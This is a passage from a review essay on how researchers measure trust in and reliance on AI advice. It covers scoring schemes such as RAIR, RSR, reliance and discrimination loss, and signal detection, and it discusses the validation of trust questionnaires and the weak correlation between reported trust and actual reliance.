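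Brain signals may be more useful when they aren't used to infer trust. De Visser and colleagues cite a robot that reached for one of two targets while a person watched. When the person's EEG showed that she had noticed a mistake, the robot could switch to the other target mid-reach. The system only had to detect that she had noticed the error, not whether she trusted the robot.

The results from driving do not carry over directly to chatbots. A driver can leave the driving to the car and look at something else, but a chatbot user has to read the answer to benefit from it. If she spends a long time on one paragraph, she may doubt it, find it interesting or have trouble understanding it. If she skims it, she may trust the chatbot, or she may have decided that the answer is useless. Kohn and colleagues' requirement of a separate area for the automation is hard to meet when the system's output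 is also what the user came to read.

Gaze could be more informative if the experimenter separated reading from checking. For example, a participant might see a chatbot's summary of a contract on the left of the screen and the contract on the right. Her glances at the contract would then be a form of monitoring, and the experimenter could see which claims she checked. This would still need testing as a measure of trust, since reading a contract takes far more effort than glancing at a road. In the study that Patton set aside, where checking also took effort, people who reported more trust checked more.

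In chat, as in other tasks, skin conductance can reflect mental effort as well as trust. Akash and colleagues cite an experiment on trust between people in text chat in which both affected it. A long, technical answer from a chatbot could therefore produce a signal that looks like distrust just because the answer is hard to read.

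## The case for scoring reliance against correctness

Even a perfect sensor for trust couldn't show whether a driver was right to trust her car. Other measures, such as how highly a person rates an AI system, whether she adopts its advice or whether she hands it her money, don't show whether her trust was justified either. Researchers who score reliance against correctness therefore hold that high trust and high reliance can't be judged good or bad without knowing whether the AI was right.

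Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain why this view has become more common. Earlier researchers mostly looked for ways to make people accept more advice. That made sense when the advice was close to perfect, or when the advisor's owner wanted acceptance for its own sake, as a bank does when it sells financial products. AI systems now take on harder tasks and make more errors, and the people who receive the advice often want to make better decisions. Someone who accepts all the advice also can't do better than the AI.

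### Eight ways a trial can end

In a judge-advisor trial, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three schemes for labeling these combinations: a traditional view, the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, and a "dominance" view from Federico Cabitza and others, who wanted to track whether an AI's influence helps or harms people.

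| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
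| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not scored | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional labels depend only on the advice and the final answer. Suppose one doctor gives up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one, and another had made the same wrong diagnosis before seeing the advice and keeps it. The traditional scheme labels both cases overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues object that the AI misled the first doctor, whereas the second would have been wrong anyway, and they consider this difference ethically important. Their scheme therefore requires an answer recorded before the advice is shown, and it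 scores only the four patterns in which exactly one of the person and the AI was right at first.

The dominance scheme labels all eight patterns, but it uses "overreliance" for any switch to the AI's answer. It therefore calls a switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one "beneficial overreliance", which is a contradiction if overreliance means acting on wrong output.

All three schemes fit yes-or-no questions best. On a question with four options, the person and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree. If the person then switches to the AI's answer, they have followed wrong advice, but the appropriateness scheme doesn't count it.

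### What 22 experiments measured

Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results and kept 22 experiments, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Twenty had a two-step design with a first and a final answer, and four showed the advice from the start; some did both. Twenty used lay participants, mostly crowd workers, and about half of the 22 listed this as a limitation.

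Sixteen experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 a rate of overreliance and 8 a rate of underreliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance (RAIR), 9 relative self-reliance (RSR), and 5 accuracy on cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so scores that account for whether the advice was right are probably less common in the field as a whole than in their sample.

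Studies can also use the same name for different formulas. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as the number of times people changed a right first answer to a wrong one because of the advice, divided by all initial disagreements. Suppose a person initially disagrees with the AI 40 times, the AI is wrong in 20 of those cases, and she follows it in 4 of the 20. Her overreliance is 10% by this formula, but 20% if the researcher divides by the 20 cases in which she could have overrelied.

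### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each kind of disagreement its own score:

- RAIR = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer / all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right
- RSR = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all cases in which the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

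Suppose Dana and Emil each disagree with an AI system on 40 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 20 of them.

| Person | Switches when the AI is right | Switches when the AI is wrong | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 32 of 40 |
| Emil | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 of 40 |

Dana and Emil both switch half the time, so their switch fractions are the same. But Dana usually switches when she should, while Emil's choices about when to switch are no better than chance.

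Neither score means much without the other. A person who always switches to the AI's advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a person who never switches has the reverse. Anyone who accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate has scores that add up to 1, whatever that rate is. Only a sum above 1 suggests that someone can tell right advice from wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows how easily a single score can mislead. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and paid them 12 cents for each correct decision. Participants judged each review, saw the AI's verdict, and then judged the review again. About half of them also saw which words had influenced the verdict. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of those shown.

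Without the highlighted words, the average RAIR was 0.30 and the average RSR was 0.72, which means that participants followed right advice 30% of the time and wrong advice 28% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognize wrong advice, but participants rejected most of the right advice too.

With the highlighted words, RAIR rose to 0.39 while RSR fell slightly, to 0.69. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people hadn't simply accepted more advice, since that would have reduced RSR significantly. The sum of the two scores rose from 1.01 to 1.08, but the published test results imply a standard error of about 0.06 for that rise if the scores vary independently, so chance could easily explain it.

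Schemmer and colleagues also set a target for these scores, calling reliance appropriate only if people with advice outperform both the AI alone and people alone. Participants who saw the highlighted words reached 56% accuracy, up from 54% on their first answers. The researchers concluded that neither group had met the target.

### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

RAIR and RSR grade each decision by its outcome, which can penalize a sensible choice. A person who knows little about a subject chooses well when she follows a system that is right 90% of the time on that kind of question, even if it is wrong this time. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore want to grade her strategy by whether she followed her own judgment or the system's according to which was more likely to be right, given what she could see. This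 is close to calibrated deference. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) combine both standards in one definition, under which people should rely on a system where it is more accurate than humans and, ideally, reject it whenever it is wrong.

Guo and colleagues add that the usual definition leads to contradictory diagnoses. In many experiments, people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the advice too little. But when researchers score the same decisions by outcome, they often find that accepting wrong advice hurts people's performance most, and conclude that people follow the advice too much.

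Their framework compares a person's earnings with those of an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and chooses whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. Suppose Grace disagrees with an AI system about 100 scans and earns $1 for each right final answer. On the 50 sharp scans, the AI is right 40 times and Grace 10 times. On the 50 blurred scans, the AI is right 20 times and Grace 30 times. The calculation goes like this:

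1. If the rational decision-maker had to follow either Grace or the AI throughout, she would choose the AI and earn $60. This is the baseline.
2. If she could choose scan by scan, she would follow the AI on sharp scans and Grace on blurred ones, and earn 40 + 30 = $70. This is the benchmark. It involves following the AI in 50% of disagreements, which is the appropriate level of reliance.
3. Grace actually follows the AI on 70 scans. A rational decision-maker who had to do the same would choose all 50 sharp scans and 20 blurred ones, and earn $66 on average. The $4 difference from the benchmark is the *reliance loss*, the cost of following the AI too often or too seldom.
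4. Grace's 70 scans include only 40 sharp ones and 30 blurred ones, so she can expect to earn just $58. The remaining $8 is the *discrimination loss*, the cost of following the AI on the wrong scans.

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the $10 gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which gives 0.4 and 0.8 here. This puts experiments with different payoffs on one scale.

Grace follows the AI more often than she should, but she would earn more if she followed it every time, so a warning to rely on it less could backfire. If she followed it on 25 sharp and 25 blurred scans, her level of reliance would be exactly right, but she would earn only $50. Her RAIR is also misleading, because following the AI on many blurred scans raises it to 0.73, above the rational decision-maker's 0.67. Her RSR is 0.35, much lower than the rational decision-maker's 0.75. Even the rational decision-maker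 does not score 1 on either measure, since she can't know in advance which sharp scans the AI will get wrong.

Scoring by payoffs also lets a researcher penalize a missed tumor far more than an unnecessary biopsy, whereas RAIR and RSR count every error equally. If the person and the AI were about equally likely to be right, choosing the wrong one to rely on lowers the expected payoff only slightly.

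Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, Gagan Bansal and others had given people AI advice on questions from a law school admission test. People with advice outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but explaining the advice didn't help, and the original researchers suspected that the explanations had caused overreliance. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance much more. If so, explanations should show where the AI tends to fail, because adjusting people's general level of trust would do little to improve performance.

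In another experiment, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged hotel reviews with an AI that was far more accurate than they were. A rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by adding the human answers to the AI's, so this experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than the AI alone.

The third study, by Riccardo Fogliato and others, was about predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and people who saw it from the start. Guo and colleagues found that answering first reduced the reliance loss but slightly increased the discrimination loss.

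The benchmark is hard to calculate for real tasks. Every hotel review is different, so researchers can't observe how often the AI would be right across many identical ones. The main calculation treats the observed outcomes as the true probabilities, which gives the imaginary decision-maker knowledge nobody could have had. This makes the benchmark too high and can inflate the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues also calculated a lower estimate by grouping similar cases, and report that it supported their conclusions.

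### Questions without a settled answer

All of these scores need a right answer to compare decisions with. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly used them for classification tasks, in which the answer is fixed and people either accept or reject the advice. A report written by generative AI may be only partly right, or useful to only some readers. Someone who asks an AI whether to leave her job may never find out what the right advice would have been.

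Even factual tasks can require a debatable decision about what counts as wrong. One experiment showed people 40 true and false news headlines with fact-checks by an older version of ChatGPT. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but it was unsure about 65% of the true ones and called another 20% of them false. The original researchers counted "unsure" as wrong, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) did the same when it reanalyzed the data. By this rule, the model was 52% accurate. A person who believed a true headline after the model said it was unsure counts as having rejected wrong advice, even though the model had not said whether the headline was true or false.

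Defenders of scoring reliance against correctness can reply that researchers may choose questions with known answers, or split a long text into claims and check each one. In medicine, a later biopsy can show whether a diagnosis was right. Where no right answer exists, researchers have no grounds for calling a change of mind overreliance.

### Cases in which the person and the AI agree

RAIR and RSR ignore every case in which the person's first answer matches the advice, because we learn little about reliance from those cases. But this discards a lot of data. In ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analyzed, people and AI systems disagreed in only about a third of cases.

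Some of the discarded cases could matter. Suppose a doctor suspects that a lump is harmless, the AI agrees, and both are wrong. Without the AI, she might have ordered another test. Her diagnosis never changed, so RAIR and RSR wouldn't capture any harm the advice did. The dominance scheme would count the case as detrimental reliance, but it can't show whether the AI influenced her. To find out, researchers could compare her with doctors who got no advice, or ask how confident she was before and after seeing the advice.

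The rule also depends heavily on the first answer. A participant who knows that advice is coming may answer carelessly at first and think properly only afterward. If she then reaches the right answer by herself and the AI happens to agree, RAIR counts this as following good advice. Paying participants for accurate first answers as well as final ones makes this less likely.

### Scores from a handful of trials

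In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right on 8 of the 16 reviews and wrong on 8, and participants' first answers were right about 55% of the time. The average participant therefore had only about four cases for each metric, so a single decision could change a score by about 25 percentage points. If a participant's first answer was right every time the AI was right, their RAIR would be undefined.

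Averages over 100 people are much steadier than individual scores. But testing whether people with higher trust ratings also rely more appropriately requires a score for each person, and noise in those scores weakens the measured correlation.

The two scores are also based on different questions for different people. RAIR includes only the questions a person first got wrong, which for experts tend to be the hard ones. If experts have a lower RAIR than novices, they may be more stubborn, or the AI's right answers may have been harder to recognize on the questions they missed.

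More trials help, especially ones with wrong advice. Researchers can also analyze all the decisions together in a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between questions. Schemmer and colleagues showed the AI's errors far more often than they would normally occur. But this made the advisor right only half the time, so rejecting most of its advice hurt people's accuracy less than it would have with the real system, which was right 86% of the time.

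### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

A person who rejects wrong advice may have spotted the error, or may reject nearly all advice and have been lucky this time. One trial can't show which, but over many trials researchers can separate the two with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice and how readily they accept advice.

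Berger and colleagues treat right advice as the signal and wrong advice as the noise. The hit rate (HR) is the share of right opposing advice that a person accepts, which is the same as RAIR. The false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of wrong opposing advice that she accepts, which on yes-or-no questions is 1 − RSR. Two scores follow:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling right advice from wrong. A negative c means she tends to accept advice, and a positive c means she tends to reject it. The table adds a third person, Farah, to the earlier example.

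| Person | HR | FAR | RAIR | RSR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Emil | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Farah | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.64 | −0.82 |

Emil and Farah have the same RSR for different reasons. Emil can't tell right advice from wrong, while Farah can do so almost as well as Dana but accepts more of both. Whether accepting more is a fault depends on how often the AI is right. With the AI right in 20 of the 40 disagreements, Dana ends with 32 right answers and Farah with 29. If the AI were right in 36 of the 40, Dana would still have 32, but Farah would have about 36.

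Across their ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that when the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its advice in only 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. Together, these rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and rejected most of both. A researcher who measured only overreliance would see just the 80% and might miss this. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements and people ended up right in about 52%, so they would have done better by always following it.

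The two scores also suggest different remedies. In one dataset, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 87% accuracy and people with 51%, so people could have done much better just by accepting more advice. In another, the AI classified book reviews as positive or negative with 84% accuracy and people with 88%. These people were already about as ready to accept advice as to reject it, and Berger and colleagues estimate that changing this balance would have helped less than improving their discrimination between correct and incorrect advice.

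Research on explanations especially benefits from distinguishing between following AI advice more often and getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. If the AI is right more often than wrong, accepting more of its advice will raise such a score.

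*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar pattern. Example-based explanations raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, and lowered RSR compared with no explanation. A general shift toward accepting the AI's advice would produce both changes. Berger and colleagues also looked at 16 sets of results from experiments with explanations and found no clear overall pattern in d′ or c.

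Signal detection also has problems. The formulas assume that judgments of right and wrong advice vary equally, and they give infinite values if someone accepts all or none of one kind of advice, which happens often with only four cases. Four of the ten datasets also lacked initial answers from the people who received advice, so Berger and colleagues had to estimate how often these people switched by comparing them with a separate group that received no advice.

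Papers may also use the same terms for different abilities. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), d′ measures how well a person can do the underlying task unaided, such as detecting a threat. An alert from the system should make that person more willing to report a threat. Someone could have a high d′ in this sense and still not know when to believe the system.

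A high d′ in Berger and colleagues' sense doesn't prove that a person evaluated the advice. She might keep her answer whenever she feels sure and switch whenever she doesn't, without reading the AI's reasons. If she tends to feel sure when she is right, she will reject more wrong advice than right advice. She is using the AI sensibly, but her skill is knowing when she is likely to be wrong. Researchers could check for this by comparing cases where her initial confidence was the same. If she still switched more often when the AI was right, something other than that confidence must have helped her recognize good advice.

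## Whether trust questionnaires are sound instruments

Scoring reliance against correctness shows whether people followed the right advice, but not what they thought of the system that gave it. Researchers usually find that out by asking people, so it matters whether the answers measure one stable attitude. A questionnaire can measure trust accurately even if trust is a poor predictor of behavior.

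Most studies of trust in AI don't report any check of this kind. Two research teams have done detailed checks, and they recommend different ways of scoring the same questionnaire.

### Testing two scales on good and bad systems

*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the validation study *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the Jian checklist and the eight-item scale that Hoffman and colleagues compiled for AI. The 1,485 participants, all living in the United States, each watched a short video of a chatbot and another of a self-driving car. One of the two systems worked well and the other failed. The good chatbot correctly answered simple questions, such as whether a mouse is smaller than an elephant. The bad one gave wrong answers, such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The good car drove safely through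 a city, while the bad one didn't seem to slow down for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Participants filled in both questionnaires after each video.

Both scales distinguished the good systems from the bad ones. On the Jian trust items, for example, the good chatbot averaged 4.53 out of 7 and the bad one 1.78. But this was an easy test, because few people would trust a chatbot that makes errors as obvious as calling the sky brown.

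Confirmatory factor analysis is a harder test. Researchers state in advance which items should belong to which factor, then check how closely the answers fit this model. Several indices measure the fit. RMSEA measures the mismatch while allowing for the model's complexity, and SRMR is roughly the average gap between the predicted and observed correlations. CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which all the items are unrelated.

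| Model | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended values | Below 0.06 | At most 0.08 | At least 0.95 |
| Jian, 12 items, one factor | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.887 |
| Jian, 10 items, separate trust and distrust factors | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.961 |
| Hoffman, 8 items, one factor | 0.073 | 0.021 | 0.986 |

The Jian checklist failed on all three indices when scored as a single scale. Scharowski and colleagues then looked for a better model and found two factors, one for trust and one for distrust. They also dropped "I am wary of the AI", which was related about equally to both factors, and "I am familiar with the AI", which was only weakly related to either.

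The revised version fits better, but the comparison was biased in its favor because the researchers tested the new model on the same data they had used to develop it. They also removed items and added a factor at the same time, so the improvement could have come from either change. When they tested each video separately, the revised checklist came close to meeting all three standards only for the bad chatbot. Comparing scores across systems is therefore risky, because a 4 for a car may not mean the same thing as a 4 for a chatbot.

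Hoffman and colleagues' scale fit much better, both overall and for each video. But seven of its eight items are positive, so it could hardly have revealed a separate distrust factor. Its good fit is evidence that the items belong together, but it doesn't show that distrust is just the absence of trust.

### Why trust and distrust may be separate

People might give the same answer to the items "The AI is reliable" and "The AI is deceptive". Someone who has never used a chatbot might disagree with both, answering 2, because she has no reason to believe either. An experienced user might agree with both, answering 6, because he finds the chatbot dependable for most tasks but has caught it presenting invented scientific references as real.

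To combine the two items into one trust score, a researcher reverses the second answer. The newcomer's answers become 2 and 6, and the experienced user's become 6 and 2. Both average 4, which looks like moderate trust. The average doesn't show that the newcomer has no opinion yet, while the experienced user has strong opinions both for and against the chatbot. The newcomer may need information about what the chatbot does well, whereas the experienced user might benefit more from a way to check its references.

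Scharowski and colleagues use a similar example, in which a person trusts a chatbot to write poems but not to find scientific literature. They draw on a 1998 framework by Roy Lewicki and others, in which trust and distrust can each be high or low independently. But the example doesn't quite require separate factors for trust and distrust, because a researcher could ask about the chatbot's poems and its references separately and get a high and a low score on the same trust scale.

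Their data are better evidence that distrust is not simply the reverse of trust. Positive emotions had a correlation of 0.40 with trust and only −0.14 with distrust. If distrust were the reverse of trust, the two correlations should be equally strong, with opposite signs.

Trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.67 across all four videos. Much of that correlation comes from the difference between good and bad systems, since nearly everyone trusts a failing system less and distrusts it more. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of only about −0.4 among people who watched the same video, although ratings bunched near the bottom of the trust scale may have weakened it. With either correlation, Scharowski and colleagues go too far when they call the two constructs independent, though they accept that their design can't settle whether trust has one dimension or two.

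The two factors could also reflect how people respond to negative statements, because every distrust item in the checklist is negatively worded and every trust item is positively worded. Researchers could test this by adding items such as "The AI is unreliable" and "The AI is open about its mistakes". If answers to the "unreliable" item grouped with answers to the "reliable" item, the factors would reflect subject matter. If they grouped with answers to the "deceptive" item, wording would be the more likely cause.

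### A three-item version

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, the second team, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), tested the Jian checklist on written stories and then shortened it. In one story, the reader had used an AI assistant to choose a phone plan. In the low-performance version, the plan turned out to have poor reception. In the low-integrity version, the assistant had listed plans from paying companies first without saying so.

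Two studies with 270 people each tested the checklist on several applications, including a self-driving car and a medical app. Trust scores were much higher for the good version of every system, by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. The scores were also fairly consistently related to people's general readiness to trust machines, but mostly not to their readiness to trust other people. This is some evidence that the checklist measures an attitude to technology, even though its designers may have based its structure on trust between people.

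McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, and "I am wary of the system" again belonged to both. A two-factor model with all 12 items fit new data fairly well, which makes it less likely that the earlier result was due to chance. They still averaged all 12 items into one trust score, which Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against.

The single score was defended on the basis of its high internal consistency. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure, was 0.94 or higher out of a maximum of 1. But alpha can't show that a scale measures only one thing. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, explains that alpha assumes a single factor and rises with the number of items. For example, a scale might have six trust items and six reverse-scored distrust items. If items correlate at 0.7 within each group and 0.3 across groups,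 they clearly form two groups, but alpha for all 12 is still 0.92.

In the short version, called the S-TIAS, people rate how much they agree that they are confident in the AI assistant, that it is reliable, and that they can trust it. McGrath and colleagues tested it in two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, by giving half the short version and half the full checklist. The short version separated good assistants from bad ones at least as well as the full one.

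One three-item trust questionnaire had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between its items. Razin and Feigh recommend an average between 0.15 and 0.50, because items with higher correlations may be redundant. The three questions are nearly the same, so the score is very consistent but measures only a narrow part of trust.

All three come from the trust factor, and none is about integrity. The average score was 2.66 when the assistant had recommended a bad plan and 2.92 when it had hidden the sponsorship. A company tracking the score would notice that something had gone wrong in either case, but couldn't tell whether its customers thought the assistant was incompetent or dishonest.

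### Why an intention is not yet an act

McGrath and colleagues also asked participants whether they would follow the system's recommendation. In the first two studies, trust scores and background variables together explained 70% to 88% of the variance in these intentions. Adding the trust score to the background variables raised the share explained by 20 to 42 percentage points. In the two later studies, adding the S-TIAS score raised it by 23 and 37 points.

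These are very large figures for psychology, but the method produced part of the match. Participants read a story, rated "I can trust the AI assistant" from 1 to 7, and then rated "I would follow the system's recommendation" on the same scale. The two statements mean nearly the same thing, and someone who wants to seem consistent will rate them similarly. The researchers had also chosen the three short-form items partly because they were closely related to intentions in the earlier studies. Testing the items on new participants guards against the possibility that this relationship arose by chance, but items chosen this way were still likely to be closely related to intentions.

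Real advice comes with circumstances that a story leaves out. A customer choosing an actual phone plan can look at a coverage map, ask a friend, or run out of time and take the first suggestion. She may also find the recommendation more convincing than she expected. Most students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues adopted the assistant's answer, but just afterward they rated their likelihood of following its advice as low. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always act on their intentions and call for tests against actual behavior.

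### Looking for a common structure

Razin and Feigh looked for what trust questionnaires have in common. They chose the most cited and best validated ones, matched factors that had different names, and combined the statistical models from experiments that used scales with several factors. Some of these scales focus on how well a machine performs and others on the person's relationship with it, while newer ones tend to cover both. They concluded that the scales converge on a single model, in which trust has several dimensions and its own set of causes. If they are right, scales that seem to compete measure different parts of the same attitude, and a short scale can be adequate if a researcher needs only one part.

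The convergence would be stronger evidence if the questionnaires were independent, but many borrow items or theories from earlier ones, which may explain some of the agreement. The meta-analysis also leaves the definition of trust open enough to include beliefs, willingness and even reliance, which Lee and See separated from trust. The questionnaires could therefore share a structure because researchers ask about the same group of things, even if some of those things are not trust.

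The timing of a questionnaire may also matter. In *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) began with items for Lee and See's three aspects of automation (performance, process and purpose). When people rated products they had not used, their answers formed only two factors, but ratings of familiar products formed all three. The two sets of products were different, so experience may not explain the result. If it does, a change in score after a month of use could partly reflect a change in how people interpret the questions.

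### Whether asking changes what people do

Some researchers prefer bodily signals to questionnaires because they worry that asking about trust alters it. *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answering a trust questionnaire affects later reliance. An AI system helped 149 participants make decisions about patterns in pictures of simple shapes. Some answered trust questions before the first block of decisions and others only before the second, so in the first block the researchers could compare people who had been asked with people who had not. They also varied the questionnaire's length.

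Neither the timing nor the length of the questionnaire had a detectable effect on how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. With about 75 people on each side of a comparison, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of just under half a standard deviation, and it could easily miss one half that size. Participants had also been told how reliable the AI was, and they relied on it accordingly. Without that information, the questions might have influenced them more.

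The experiment also gave each person only one questionnaire. Rating their trust after every trial would remind people of it dozens of times, which could affect their behavior even if a single questionnaire doesn't.

### Faults in the wording

Some checklist items, such as whether the system is deceptive or behaves in an underhanded manner, assume that it has motives. The bad chatbot in the videos only gave wrong answers, yet its average distrust score was 4.60, compared with 2.13 for the good one. It seems more likely that many viewers used "deceptive" to mean "wrong" than that they suspected someone had designed the chatbot to mislead. If so, the distrust factor partly measures mistakes. These items make more sense for the phone-plan assistant with hidden sponsors, because in that case a company did have a motive.

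Another item asks people whether they are suspicious of the AI's "intent, action or, outputs". A user who doubts a chatbot's answers but sees no bad intent has to decide which of the two to rate, and the researcher won't know which one the user chose.

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the wording of items in established questionnaires, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". This can affect the answers, because people judge the same technology differently depending on what it is called.

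Single questions are quick, and researchers can repeat them during a task. But if a participant misreads the only question, no other answer can offset the mistake. Suppose several questions measure the same attitude and the correlation between any two is 0.5. The reliability is then 0.5 for one question, 0.75 for three and 0.92 for 12. Researchers also can't tell from a single question whether a low score means distrust or a lack of experience.

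Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. If it makes someone answer one point higher on every item, her S-TIAS score rises by a full point, because all three items are positive. Her score on Hoffman and colleagues' scale rises by 0.75. On the 12-item checklist with reverse scoring, seven items push her score up and five push it down, so it rises by only 0.17. Scoring trust and distrust separately removes this protection, since both scores rise by a point. People who agree with everything then appear both trusting and distrustful, which makes trust and distrust look more separate than they are.

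### How far validated scales solve the problem

Defenders of questionnaires reply that most of these faults are reasons to use better questionnaires and to leave them unchanged once researchers have validated them. Scharowski and colleagues, for example, ask others to keep the exact items and response options of the Hoffman scale they tested. Using validated questionnaires unchanged addresses the problems with homemade scales, casual rewording and single questions, and makes studies easier to compare.

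Keeping the questionnaire intact is a weaker answer for the Jian checklist, because researchers disagree on what the intact version is. One team recommends ten items and two scores, while the other accepts 12 items and one score, or just three items. Both teams replaced "system" with a term for AI in at least some of their studies. Keeping the original wording would also keep the item about familiarity and the one that covers three things at once.

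Validation on videos and short stories also does not show that a scale works for people who have used a system for months. The tests so far support using these scales to find out which of two versions of a system the same kind of people trust more, especially when the difference is large. Hoffman and colleagues' scale is the safer choice for that purpose, and the S-TIAS is useful when people have to answer repeatedly. If a researcher suspects that users think a system is dishonest, separate trust and distrust scores from the Jian checklist are more informative, provided she checks that the two factors also appear in her own data.

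## Whether people who report more trust rely more

Many researchers use trust ratings to predict reliance, or reliance to measure trust. Patton objects that they often treat the two "as if they have a correlation of 1".

### An average correlation of 0.15

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both trust in automation and reliance on it, and concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more. The data appear in Patton's 2023 dissertation, where she compared answers to any trust questionnaire, given at any point in a study, with how often people switched the automation on or followed its output.

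The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, so trust ratings accounted for about 2% of the variance in reliance. If both measures follow a bell curve, the person who reports more trust in a randomly chosen pair of participants will also rely more about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated.

The average is less precise than it looks. Patton counts 14 articles on trust and reliance, but the 25 correlations she lists come from only ten of them, and some share participants. One article supplies six correlations from samples of 58 and 98 people. Another supplies five, three from separate groups of 120 people and two apparently from the same 360 people combined. If each article counts once, the average rises to 0.23, or about 5% of the variance. Weighting the correlations by number of participants gives 0.16, but half of the weight then comes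 from the article with 360 people.

The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from a sample of only six people, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.97. The lowest, −0.23, comes from a sample of 18. Correlations from samples of 50 or more still range from −0.22 to 0.45, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. The link between reported trust and reliance probably differs from task to task, so 0.15 may not describe any particular task well.

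Patton's average also combines different decisions. The correlation with trust averages 0.07 for switching automation on, 0.13 for obeying an alert and 0.21 for accepting an "all clear". An operator who distrusts a fire alarm may still respond to every alert, because ignoring a real one would be disastrous. The samples are too small and too entangled to show which decision is most closely related to trust.

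Missing results could also have affected the average. One article reported a significant correlation between trust and accepting an "all clear", but gave no figure for the nonsignificant correlation between trust and obeying alerts. Leaving out weak correlations makes an average too high. Patton also had to omit many papers that lacked the necessary statistics, and their correlations are unknown.

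### When a system becomes more accurate

Patton looked separately at experiments that varied how often the automation was right. Greater accuracy consistently raised both trust and reliance. In one experiment, both rose even though the researchers changed only what participants believed about the automation's accuracy.

In the published review, Patton and Wickens add that greater accuracy raised trust ratings twice as fast as reliance. Comparing the two requires a common scale. Suppose a system improves from 70% to 90% accuracy, the average trust rating rises from 4 to 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and people follow 80% of its advice instead of 70%. Trust has risen by 20% of its possible range and reliance by 10%, or half as much. Dividing each change by the typical difference between people instead could give a different ratio from the same data.

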